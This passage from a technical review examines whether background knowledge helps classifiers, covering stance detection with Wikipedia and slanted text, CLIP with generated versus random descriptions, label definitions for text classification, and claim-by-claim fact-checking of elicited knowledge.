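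Each model labelled the tweets without background and then with four kinds of background. One was a Wikipedia excerpt about the target, and another was a summary GPT-4o mini wrote from a web search. For the other two, GPT-4o mini rewrote the excerpt to lean for or against the target, with instructions to be discreet and leave the facts unchanged. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the eight models.

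| Background in the prompt | COVID-19-Stance | P-Stance | SemEval 2016 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −5.7 | −5.3 | −2.3 | −4.4 |
| Web search | −8.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Wikipedia, slanted in favour | −5.9 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.4 |
| Wikipedia, slanted against | −9.3 | −9.1 | −6.1 | −8.2 |

With the plain Wikipedia text, accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Macro F1 fell in 20 of them, by up to 15.7 points. The largest fall with web search was 18.3 points, and with slanted text it was 27.9, for the smallest Llama model on SemEval.

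Larger models generally lost less accuracy. With plain Wikipedia text, the smallest Qwen model lost an average of 6.1 points and the largest lost 1.6. The leading models of late 2026 might therefore lose little, although GPT-4o mini lost 9.1 points on the COVID tweets.

The four exceptions in macro F1 were all on P-Stance, where some models gained macro F1 while losing accuracy (Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.1 points and lost 5.3, respectively). The scoring probably explains this. P-Stance has only the labels "favour" and "against", and Nguyen and Kim counted "none" and "neutral" as invalid answers. If the scoring program treats invalid answers as a third class, no tweet belongs to that class, so its F1 is zero and the average drops by a third.

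GPT-4o mini's scores without background fit this explanation. Its accuracy was 80.9% and its macro F1 was 53.8%, almost exactly two-thirds as high. If background stopped a model from ever answering "none" about one politician, macro F1 would rise sharply even if more of the labels were wrong, so accuracy is the safer measure on P-Stance.

### How far labels move towards the background

To find out why accuracy fell, Nguyen and Kim asked each classifier what stance the background text itself took. They then counted how often labels moved towards that stance. Write t for the background text, s for the stance that the classifier M sees in it, and g(x) for the correct label of tweet x. M(x | t) is the classifier's label with the background and M(x | ∅) its label without. The *net adoption rate* is

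NAR = P[M(x | t) = s] − P[M(x | ∅) = s]

where P is the share of tweets that meet the condition. The *harmful adoption rate* covers only tweets whose label changes to s:

HAR = P[M(x | t) = s, M(x | ∅) ≠ s, g(x) ≠ s] − P[M(x | t) = s, M(x | ∅) ≠ s, g(x) = s]

Suppose a classifier labels 100 tweets about face masks, with and without a background text that it considers favourable to masks. Without the text, it labels 40 tweets "favour". With the text, 20 other tweets change to "favour" and 5 change from "favour" to another label, for a total of 55. The net adoption rate is 55% − 40%, or 15 points. If 13 of the 20 tweets that changed to "favour" don't favour masks and 7 do, the harmful adoption rate is 13% − 7%, or 6 points.

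The harmful adoption rate differs from the loss of accuracy. Suppose 3 of those 13 tweets already had a wrong label, such as "against" for a neutral tweet, so only 10 are harmful flips. Suppose also that, of the 5 tweets that moved away from "favour", 3 became right and 2 became wrong. That makes 12 harmful flips and 10 helpful ones, so accuracy falls by only 2 points.

Nguyen and Kim calculated net and harmful adoption rates for four of the models. The average net adoption rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in 10 of 12 when they used the text's sentiment (positive or negative) instead of its stance. The average harmful adoption rate was positive for every model and dataset.

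The net adoption rate is better evidence than the harmful rate that the text's attitude influences the labels, because chance alone would tend to make the harmful rate positive. Most tweets that a fairly accurate classifier has not labelled "favour" aren't favourable, so random changes to "favour" would mostly be wrong. The study also had no control text, such as an article on an unrelated subject, so some of the loss may come from adding any text to the prompt, although longer texts did not cause significantly larger losses.

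### Reasoning, fine-tuning and older classifiers

Nguyen and Kim also had the same four models reason step by step before answering, and told them to integrate the background without automatically adopting its stance. Adding the background still lowered scores in most cases. The largest average fall in macro F1 was 16.7 points without solved examples in the prompt (Claude 3 Haiku) and 9.5 points with them (GPT-4o mini), both on the COVID tweets.

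Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, reduced the harm much more. Nguyen and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the background in the prompt, and compared them with versions fine-tuned without it. Before fine-tuning, the background lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. After three passes through the training data, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.4 points, depending on the size of the added component they trained. With the larger component, accuracy was still lower with background in 25 of 48 cases, so fine-tuning did not make the background useful.

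This helps to explain why earlier research found that background improves stance detection. In *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection*, He, Mokhberian and Lerman (2022) built WS-BERT from BERT, a small language model that researchers usually fine-tune for a single task. WS-BERT learns from labelled posts together with Wikipedia summaries. When Nguyen and Kim trained it on their datasets, plain Wikipedia text raised its accuracy by 0.2 points on COVID-19-Stance and 1.0 on P-Stance, but lowered it by 1.2 on SemEval.

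Wikipedia text can do little good or harm in this set-up, because each system handles one target and sees the same summary beside every tweet. The summary can't help the system tell one tweet from another, and the system can learn to ignore it during training. This would also explain why slanted text barely affected WS-BERT. On the COVID tweets, accuracy rose by 0.4 points with text slanted against the target and by 0.2 points with text slanted in favour.

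The summaries helped more when the target was new to the system. In He and colleagues' tests on P-Stance, background raised average macro F1 from 82.1% to 82.8% when the training and test tweets concerned the same politician, and from 62.5% to 68.3% when they concerned different politicians. On VAST, a set of newspaper readers' comments on thousands of topics, it raised the score from 70.1% to 75.3% for topics absent from the training data. He and colleagues suggest that training with imperfect summaries made the system better at handling irrelevant text. A chat model given background only in its prompt does not get this training for the task.

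### Gains with filtered text

*Stance Detection on Social Media with Background Knowledge* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported gains without fine-tuning the chat model. Most of the background came from Wikipedia. A search program picked relevant sections for each post, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) summarised what was relevant to the post and the target or answered "None". *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the method as first obtaining the model's own knowledge of the background.

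In a separate step, ChatGPT used its own knowledge to rewrite each post, spelling out slang, abbreviations and hashtags. For instance, it could turn "POTUS" into "President of the United States". ChatGPT then classified the rewritten post using the filtered background. It scored higher with these additions than without them in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.7 points.

Li and colleagues found gains where Nguyen and Kim found losses. A better classifier can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than the GPT-4o mini that Nguyen and Kim used. The baselines may explain part of it. In five of the six comparisons, the scores for ChatGPT alone came from another research group's paper. On P-Stance, ChatGPT scored 83.1% alone, 81.3% with only the Wikipedia background, 80.7% with only the rewritten posts, and 83.2% with both. Either each addition does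 harm that disappears when they are combined, or the borrowed baseline isn't comparable with the new runs.

Li and colleagues ran the baseline for COVID-19-Stance themselves, so that comparison is the most reliable. The average score rose from 69.3% to 71.6%, but about four-fifths of the gain came from the face masks target, which rose by 7.7 points. The other three targets gained between 0.2 and 1.3 points. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's results for significance because its answers were the same on every run. They could still have tested whether the difference was larger than chance variation between posts would produce.

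Filtering is a plausible reason for the rest of the difference. Nguyen and Kim gave the models the same unfiltered excerpt with every tweet about a target, while Li and colleagues removed whatever ChatGPT classified as irrelevant to the post. When they compared retrieval methods, Li and colleagues found that poorly selected or unfiltered Wikipedia text could lower the scores. Three evaluators judged the filtered background relevant to the post in 96% of 500 sampled cases.

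Automatic retrieval can also pick the wrong subject. Yan, Zhou and Tsang (2024), in *Collaborative Knowledge Infusion for Low-resource Stance Detection*, found that a Wikipedia search for the target "breaking the law" returned a heavy metal song. Their system also searches the web and keeps the text closest in meaning to the target. This should help exclude the song, but it wouldn't remove a relevant text that favors one side.

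### Descriptions and notes written by a model

The studies above mostly used retrieved text. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) directly tested knowledge generated by GPT-4o mini. The model wrote one short description of each target, which was used for every tweet about that target, and a separate note on the context of each tweet. The prompt for the notes included an instruction not to interpret the tweet.

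Beck and colleagues tested four open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters as classifiers on four datasets, each with and without ten solved examples in the prompt, for eight settings in total. The shared description raised the classifiers' average macro F1 by 0.2 to 5.1 points in seven settings. The notes were more specific but lowered it by 0.4 to 5.4 points in all eight.

The researchers also counted helpful and harmful flips for one classifier, GPT-OSS-20B. These are its results without solved examples, averaged over three runs.

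| Dataset | Tweets | Shared description: helpful / harmful flips | Note for each tweet: helpful / harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tweets on COVID measures | 3,046 | 289 / 175 | 193 / 410 |
| COVID-19-Stance | 1,017 | 125 / 65 | 150 / 111 |
| SemEval 2016 | 859 | 114 / 73 | 147 / 120 |
| Company mergers | 9,263 | 738 / 746 | 680 / 1,321 |

The shared description raised accuracy by 3.7 to 5.9 points on the first three datasets, but it also changed the labels of 6% to 8% of all tweets from right to wrong. Some of these labels would have changed anyway, because the classifier's answers varied between runs. The notes lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the German tweets and the mergers, but raised it by 3 to 4 points on the other two datasets. The notes therefore harmed GPT-OSS-20B less than the average of the four classifiers suggests.

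On COVID-19-Stance, the notes seem to have pushed the classifiers towards labelling neutral tweets as opinionated. When a note turned a correct label into a wrong one, the new label was "favour" or "against" about 95% of the time and "none" 5%. About two-thirds of the tweets in this dataset take a side, so "none" would have been a much more common mistake if the new labels had been random. The German tweets showed a similar pattern, but this is weaker evidence because 80% of them are neutral, and a neutral tweet can only be mislabelled as opinionated.

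One cause was that GPT-4o mini interpreted the tweets despite the instruction. One tweet, with abortion as the target, was about people behaving in an undignified way to gain attention. GPT-4o mini wrote that it "reflects a general frustration with human behavior", but the correct label was "none". Beck and colleagues searched the notes for words that attribute an attitude, such as "criticises" or "endorses", and found them in 40% to 49% of the notes in the three datasets other than mergers.

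Without solved examples, GPT-OSS-20B did worse with notes that contained such words than with the others. On COVID-19-Stance, macro F1 rose by 0.7 points for tweets whose notes contained them and by 4.8 points for the rest. On SemEval, it fell by 0.8 points for the first group and rose by 3.5 for the second. But notes without these words still lowered macro F1 by 3.5 points on the German tweets, so the wording can't be the only cause. With solved examples, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared on the German tweets and reversed on SemEval.

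In the merger tweet task, a true description can reveal too much. The classifier must decide whether a tweet supports, refutes, merely comments on or is unrelated to the claim that one company will buy another. GPT-4o mini's description of the purchase of the insurer Aetna by the pharmacy chain CVS Health states that the companies completed it in November 2018. People posted many of the tweets while the deal was still a rumour. A classifier told that the deal went through could label a doubtful tweet as supporting the claim, although Beck and colleagues didn't test for this.

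This study and Nguyen and Kim's share one classifier, Qwen2.5-32B, which allows a rough comparison of retrieved and generated background. Wikipedia text lowered the classifier's macro F1 by 3.8 points on COVID-19-Stance and 1.8 on SemEval, while GPT-4o mini's descriptions raised it by 1.8 and 6.2 points on the same datasets. The descriptions were limited to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which may have left less room for irrelevant or one-sided detail. But the prompts also differed, and Beck and colleagues could recover only about a fifth of the original tweets, so the source of the text may not explain the difference.

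### Background for reasoning, and an argument for every label

*Stance Reasoner* (2024) also gets its background knowledge from a language model, which then reasons from it to a stance. Zhang and colleagues found that this method scored higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on SemEval (66.8% against 63.0%) and P-Stance (80.0% against 75.3%). It scored slightly lower on Weibo-SD, a set of Chinese comments about news events (50.8% against 51.4%).

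A likely reason is that the model had little information about these events. A method that used short background texts supplied with the Weibo-SD dataset, and also defined each label explicitly, reached 60.6%. One target was a news story about the online bullying of a violent man's wife and daughter, where "favour" could mean supporting the family or supporting the bullying. Defining the labels may therefore account for much of the improvement.

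Zhang and colleagues' own system retrieves background from the web, has a model filter it for each post, and adds separate analyses of the labels and of irony. With GPT-3.5 it scored 74.7% on SemEval, 85.1% on P-Stance and 68.5% on Weibo-SD. These scores are the highest of any GPT-3.5 method in the comparison, but they measure the whole system, not the background alone.

In another approach, a model writes a rationale (an argument for a label), which is passed to a trained classifier. A rationale for a single label could push the classifier towards that label, much as a slanted description does. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* by having the model gather reasons for all four possible labels: support, against, neutral and irrelevant. The classifier then learns from labelled examples how to weigh these generated texts.

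Their system reached F1 scores of 84.1% on SemEval, 85.0% on the merger tweets and 79.2% on a new Japanese dataset. It also adds facts from a structured database and uses a specialised classifier, so the scores don't show how much the rationales contributed. Someone who only writes prompts could also ask for the best case for every label, but would have no training step to teach the classifier which arguments to discount.

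## Whether generated class descriptions help because of what they say

In Beck and colleagues' tests, one short generated description per target usually raised the classifiers' scores. That gain doesn't prove that the classifiers used the content of the descriptions, since any extra text might help. Researchers have tested this most directly in image classification, by replacing the descriptions with random words and characters.

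### How CLIP uses a description

Most of these experiments use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training made each image's embedding similar to its caption's. To classify a photo, a program compares the photo's embedding with those of "a photo of a waffle", "a photo of a pancake" and so on, and picks the label whose text has the most similar embedding.

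Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, added class-level knowledge to this procedure. They asked GPT-3 which features distinguish each class in a photo and attached every feature to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". If D(c) is the set of these descriptions for class c, and φ(d, x) is the similarity between description d and image x, the score of the class is the average

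s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x), over all d in D(c)

and the image goes to the class with the highest score. Suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to the waffle's "round shape" and 0.34 to its "grid pattern", but 0.31 and 0.27 to the two descriptions of a pancake. The averages are 0.32 and 0.29, so the label is "waffle", even though the pancake's round shape matched slightly better than the waffle's.

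Menon and Vondrick reported that adding descriptions raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Most of that gain depended on the wording of the baseline. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) began every prompt with "a photo of a", and adding descriptions then raised accuracy only from 62.0% to 63.1%.

Descriptions helped much more with things missing from CLIP's training data. OpenAI trained CLIP before the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and before the word game Wordle became popular. Menon and Vondrick added a few images of each to the ImageNet photos. CLIP ranked all of them among its ten best matches when given GPT-3's descriptions, but with the names alone it found none of the Wordle images and a tenth of the ship's. Random text could hardly have produced this result, but these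 are only two classes, and the researchers chose them because they were new to CLIP.

### Random text in place of descriptions

Roth and colleagues kept the class names and replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), a method they named WaffleCLIP. They also tried several ways of giving classes the wrong descriptions. The table shows average accuracy on eight datasets, which include everyday objects, birds, food and satellite photos.

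| Text after the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| The same randomly chosen descriptions for every class | 58.2% |
| The class's own descriptions, with the words shuffled | 57.6% |
| The complete list of another class | 55.0% |

With one version of CLIP, random text did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. With two others, the descriptions did better by 0.2 and 0.6 points. WaffleCLIP, the method that uses random text, had 30 prompts per class, more than GPT-3's lists provided. The number of prompts doesn't explain the whole result, because about two-thirds of the gain remained when every class got the same few descriptions, as many as in an average list.

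The likely cause is averaging, which *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) credits with reducing the noise in the embedding of a class name. Write the similarity between an image and prompt i as

φ_i = m + u + e_i

where m is how well the image really matches the class, u is an error shared by all prompts with that class name, and e_i is an error caused by the wording of prompt i. If the wording errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, averaging n prompts reduces this part to σ/√n. With 30 prompts, it falls to about 18% of its original size. The added text needs no meaning for this to work, as long as it varies the wording. Roth and colleagues also added random numbers directly to the embedding of the class name, which didn't help. This fits the explanation, because every altered copy still has the wording error of the prompt it came from.

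GPT-3's descriptions nevertheless changed more labels than random text did, both correctly and incorrectly, even on datasets where random text gave higher accuracy. The two also worked better together. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to random text and a word for the images' general category raised accuracy from 59.5% to 60.2%.

Wrong descriptions lowered accuracy on average, so the content of descriptions does affect CLIP's classifications. Swapping lists between classes lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.1% to 59.6%. But accuracy on bird species stayed at 52.5%, probably because the lists for different birds are so similar that one works as well as another. Similar lists can also make classes harder to separate. On a dataset of car models, GPT-3's correct lists lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%, and Roth and colleagues suspect this happened because different BMWs got the same generic BMW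 features.

In another test, they scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. Accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.0%. Liu and colleagues had got their best results by keeping only the highest probability, but their classifier processed a statement together with the question and could make inferences from it, which CLIP can't do.

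The most useful addition was a single word for what all the classes have in common, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle". It raised plain CLIP's average accuracy from 57.3% to 59.0%, although only five of the eight datasets had a suitable word. On satellite photos, where labels such as "industrial" are vague, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 48.9%. Such a word also makes clear which meaning of a name is intended. Without one, GPT-3 described the dish Peking duck as having webbed feet, and in Menon and Vondrick's tests it described the Vespa, a scooter, as a wasp, which is what the name means in Italian.

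### Removing the class name

WaffleCLIP kept the class name in every prompt. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed it to test the descriptions alone, using a smaller version of CLIP and the descriptions from Menon and Vondrick's study.

| Text in the prompt | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name | 55.3% |
| Class name and GPT-3's descriptions | 59.5% |
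| GPT-3's descriptions without the class name | 15.5% |
| Five phrases per class, chosen from GPT-3's by looking at images | 19.4% |
| Five phrases per class, chosen from a larger collection | 23.8% |

Gare and colleagues conclude that the descriptions supply little visual evidence and that the accuracy comes from the class name. An earlier test with long documents about each class had a similar result. In *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024), CLIP identified 57.6% of birds when given the document and the name, and 14.1% when given the document alone.

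But 15.5% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the descriptions contain information about the classes. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this with a control. Without class names, descriptions written by Llama 3 gave 11.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and the same kind of descriptions assigned to classes at random gave 0.08%.

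Ma and colleagues measured how much this information adds to the class name by using the name in exactly one prompt and leaving it out of all the others, so that the descriptions couldn't help by rewording the name. Averaged over seven datasets, plain CLIP scored 50.6% and CLIP with GPT-3's descriptions scored 51.2%. With five descriptions per class chosen from the same collection using sample images, the score was 54.0%. The researchers gave the name whatever weight worked best for each method and dataset, so all the gains may be slightly too high.

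The selection method favours descriptions that fit one class but not the classes most similar to it. For example, "sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, whereas "is a seabird" fits both. GPT-3 had produced both useful and useless phrases, and nothing in its lists showed which were which.

In Gare and colleagues' test, choosing phrases by image raised accuracy from 15.5% to 19.4%. The pool of phrases was the same, so the gain came from the choice. But that choice relied on labelled photos, which GPT-3 never had, and labelled photos can make even meaningless text useful. When the researchers trained a classifier on each photo's similarity to 1,024 random strings, it reached 65.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.1% for real phrases. Part of the gain from choosing by image may therefore reflect the labels more than the meaning of the phrases.

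Another option is to generate the descriptions from images. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model described ten pictures of each class, and a language model merged the ten descriptions into one. This should avoid mistakes like the one with the wasp, because the pictures show which meaning of the label is intended.

### Red strawberries and pencil drawings

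Gare and colleagues use GPT-3's description of a strawberry as a small red fruit to show how a description can fail when the data change. The description helps with photos, but in ImageNet-Sketch, a version of ImageNet made of drawings, every strawberry is a colourless line drawing. Although "red" is still true of strawberries, it doesn't apply to these images and lowers the score of the right class.

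The strawberry is not typical of the sketches, since descriptions raised overall accuracy on them from 31.6% to 33.8%. Putting "a photo of a" before the class name achieved most of that gain without descriptions, reaching 33.3%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and tattoos, descriptions slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 58.1% to 57.3%. Roth and colleagues found a similar drop with another version of CLIP, from 66.0% to 65.1%, while random characters, which can't create a false expectation about colour, raised accuracy to 67.3%.

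Using ordinary photos to choose the phrases didn't solve this problem. Five phrases per class chosen this way, used with the class name, gave only 56.3% accuracy on ImageNet-R. Describing the new collection worked better. Gare and colleagues compared unlabelled images from each collection with ordinary ImageNet photos, picked the five words that fit the collection better than the photos, such as "cartoon" and "painting", and wrote prompts like "a cartoon photo of a strawberry". Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 35.3% on the sketches and from 58.2% to 59.3% on ImageNet-R.

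### Accurate descriptions and comparative ones

Inaccuracy doesn't seem to be the main reason descriptions add so little. In *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (Saha, Van Horn and Maji, 2024), people checked GPT-4's descriptions of four to six classes per dataset against online sources and judged 96% correct for birds, 90% for aircraft and 96% for cars. Yet adding such descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy on birds only from 50.5% to 50.7%, and accuracy on cars fell slightly. The check covered few classes and didn't test whether a description distinguished a class from similar ones.

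CLIP itself was part of the problem. After Saha and colleagues trained it further on images paired with generated descriptions, its accuracy on classes left out of that training rose by an average of 4 to 5 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra images, but the result suggests that accurate descriptions become more useful once a classifier can match them to images.

Asking the generator better questions also helps. Plain CLIP gets 51.4% of bird species right, but the right species is among its five best guesses 83.5% of the time, so most mistakes are between similar birds. In *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) therefore asked GPT-4o how to tell each class from the classes most similar to it, and averaged the results over 13 datasets.

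| Text after the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.8% |
| Ordinary descriptions from GPT-4o | 59.1% |
| Comparative descriptions from GPT-4o | 60.0% |
| Comparative descriptions, filtered with labelled images | 62.4% |

Without the class name, comparative descriptions scored 34.7% and ordinary ones 23.7%, so the comparative descriptions had more distinctive content. With the name, some of their advantage came from having more descriptions to average, because the comparative method asks about several neighbours. When Lee and colleagues kept five random descriptions of each kind, the lead shrank from 0.9 points to 0.35. With five chosen by image, the lead was 2.3 points. Comparative questions seem to produce more good descriptions, but also enough poor ones that filtering matters. For aircraft and cars, GPT-4o sometimes mentioned seats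 or engines, which the photos rarely show.

In *Generate, Transduct, Adapt*, Saha, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for new features only for pairs of classes that CLIP confused. Their system also used similarities among the test images. With CLIP unchanged, the system's accuracy was 65.6% with or without the new features. When CLIP was also retrained on the system's most confident labels, the features raised accuracy from 66.8% to 67.5%.

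### Label definitions for text

In text classification, the definition usually goes into the prompt of a language model, which can process it as an instruction. *Definitions Matter* (Peskine, Korenčić et al., 2023) tested such definitions with GPT-3.5 on 823 tweets and nine COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The model classified whether each tweet mentioned each theory. The prompts contained the theory's name alone, the name with a definition written by people, or the name with a definition generated by GPT-3.5.

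To generate a definition, the researchers gave the model 25 tweets that mentioned the theory and 25 that didn't, and asked what the first group had in common. They withheld the theory's name so that the model would rely on the tweets. They repeated this with five different samples, which gave 45 definitions. Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for random ones.

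| Definition in the prompt | MCC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 33.1% | 85.2% |
| Generated from examples | 0.442 | 37.1% | 83.1% |
| Written by people | 0.516 | 46.4% | 82.3% |

The definitions helped mainly by reducing false alarms. When the prompt gave only the name, two out of three tweets that GPT-3.5 flagged didn't mention the theory. The human definitions had an advantage because they came from the guidelines the annotators followed when labelling the tweets. A small model fine-tuned on labelled tweets did far better than any of these prompts, with an MCC of 0.780.

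The generated definitions varied with the sample of tweets. For the theory that authorities suppressed effective cures, one sample led to a definition about a "deep state" blocking the drug hydroxychloroquine, partly to stop Trump rallies. Another led to "the use of hydroxychloroquine (HCQ) as a possible treatment for COVID-19", which would also cover a tweet about an ordinary clinical trial. For Satanism, results were worse with generated definitions than with none. Two of the generated definitions in the paper by Peskine and colleagues focus on vaccines or microchips as the biblical "mark of the beast", while the human definition is about satanists, rituals and occult symbols.

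Some evidence suggests that the content of the definitions mattered. Definitions closer in meaning to the human-written ones worked better (a rank correlation of 0.38), but longer ones didn't (0.06), and similar definitions led to similar labels (0.41). These correlations combine nine theories, however, and a theory that is easy to recognise may also be easy to define. The study had no control text, such as the definition of a different theory.

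Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a control in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*. They gave a current generator, GPT-5.6 Sol, only the label names and a task description. It wrote a definition of each label and rules for telling similar labels apart, such as assigning work on algorithms to computer science and work on circuits to electrical engineering. Two small models then classified the texts. The table shows their accuracy on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels.

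| Text given to the classifier | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All label names | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| All label names with descriptions | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| A shortlist of 15 labels with definitions | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| The same shortlist with up to five relevant rules | 77.5% | 73.4% |

Some of the gain in the lower rows comes from the shortlist, which removes 62 labels before the classifier sees the question. To test whether the rules' content mattered, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen five rules picked at random from those for the shortlisted labels. Accuracy was 76.7%, slightly lower than with no rules. Relevant rules therefore helped because of their content, but by less than a point for this model. There was no comparable test for the definitions.

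GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86.0% when it classified the questions itself. Giving Qwen the shortlist and GPT-5.6 Sol's definitions and rules closed only about half the gap between that score and Qwen's score with bare label names. The reason to use the definitions and rules is that Qwen is cheaper to run. Writing them cost $3.40, after which Qwen classified 1,000 questions for 6 cents, compared with $4.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

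### From CLIP to a chat model

The averaging explanation applies to a chat model only if the user runs several prompts for each item and averages the results. With a single prompt, extra text could still help in other ways that don't depend on its content, such as by repeating the label names. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a definition is correct unless the user has also tried a control text.

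CLIP is also much worse than a chat model at using a definition. Averaging the similarities is equivalent to comparing the image with one averaged text embedding, which can't represent a condition such as "below 12 g/dL, or below 11 in early pregnancy". Shuffling the words of the descriptions lowered CLIP's score by only about a point. A chat model can apply such a condition to a patient's record, so a correct definition can help it more than any description helps CLIP.

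A false definition can also cause more errors. Mentioning webbed feet in the description of Peking duck has little effect when the class name and several other phrases count towards the same average. But a chat model may apply the hospital's false threshold to every patient.

Two findings probably hold for both kinds of model: definitions are more useful when they distinguish a label from the labels most similar to it, and they can fail when the items change. The label name probably matters for both too, at least when it has a common meaning. A strong chat model has already learned what "anaemia" or "card payment fee charged" means, so it may gain little from a definition that another model wrote from the same name.

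But some labels have meanings specific to their dataset. The annotators of the conspiracy tweets had written definitions and still had to discuss regularly what their categories covered. A model given only the word "Satanism" can't infer what they decided. It would need their guidelines or a good sample of their labelled tweets.

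## Checking the knowledge against sources and experts

Before pasting elicited knowledge into a prompt, a user can compare it with sources outside the model, such as annotation guidelines, statutes and WHO's haemoglobin cutoffs. This can catch errors that SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy miss, such as a wrong threshold that the model gives every time. But the comparison takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can let the hospital's false threshold into the prompt.

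### Scoring a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method on which most automated checkers build. A text is rarely all true or all false. In the short biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the study, 40% of single sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and compared every fact with a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia. The score of a text y is

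f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

and a model's score is the average over the texts it produces, leaving out requests that it declines.

Freelancers checked the facts in ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Each biography contained about 35 facts, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. The share fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often. Facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than facts near the start, so a long generated description may get worse as it goes on.

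The score assumes that nobody disputes whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption is usually false for elicited knowledge. A description of anaemia with nine true remarks and the false threshold from the hospital example scores 90%, but that threshold alone can cause all 110 harmful flips in the example. A user should therefore check the verdict on each fact as well as the score.

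The SAFE method (Wei and colleagues, 2024) kept this approach and added a separate step to make each claim understandable on its own. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) explains that this step focuses on pronouns and other references to things named earlier. It would turn "she ruled until 1558" into "Mary I of England ruled until 1558".

### How the false threshold passes

Suppose the hospital asks the chat model which haemoglobin level defines anaemia in women and gets the answer, "Anaemia means a haemoglobin level below 13 g/dL. It often causes tiredness." A checker splits this into two claims and, to make them self-contained, replaces "it" with "anaemia" in the second. The first has no pronoun and looks complete, so the checker leaves it unchanged. But the words "in women" appeared only in the question, so they are missing from the claim.

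The checker then searches for evidence and compares it with the claim. The result depends on which version of the claim it received.

| Claim | Passage found in WHO's guideline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia means haemoglobin below 13 g/dL | Men: below 13 g/dL | Supported |
| Anaemia in women means haemoglobin below 13 g/dL | Non-pregnant women: below 12 g/dL | Contradicted |

With the shorter version, both claims pass and the text scores 100%. The source is current, the passage is genuine and the verdict is correct for the claim as worded, but the error occurred before the search began.

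Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a test for such losses. Write C for the claim as extracted and C_max for the same claim with all its context restored. The checker searches separately for each, which gives the evidence sets E_C and E_max. The missing context matters if the two verdicts differ, for example if

E_C supports C, but E_max does not support C_max

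The hospital's claim fails this test because the passage about men supports C and the passage about women contradicts C_max. The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. If the chat model had correctly replied "below 12 g/dL", a checker that dropped the words "in women" might have found the men's threshold and rejected a true statement.

A short claim and its full version can get the same verdict even when the evidence for the short one is wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that someone named Miller "has been described as an architect". The original sentence called him the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions would pass, so the researchers also check whether the evidence found for the short claim supports the full one.

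The extraction method Claimify takes both the question and the answer as input and adds inferred context in square brackets, as in "Anaemia [in women] means a haemoglobin level below 13 g/dL". If a sentence has several possible meanings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify excludes it. Such a sentence is also a poor choice for a classification prompt, because the classifier could apply the wrong meaning.

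### How small a claim should be

Splitting a text into smaller claims makes errors easier to locate, but it can separate a claim from its conditions. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MedSNIP*, using 276 medical answers for which doctors had already labelled 5,755 atomic claims as true or false. Some of these claims meant little alone, such as "the factors include the individual's age". The researchers grouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets", which kept together related details such as a laboratory value and its reference range, or a recommendation and the condition for it.

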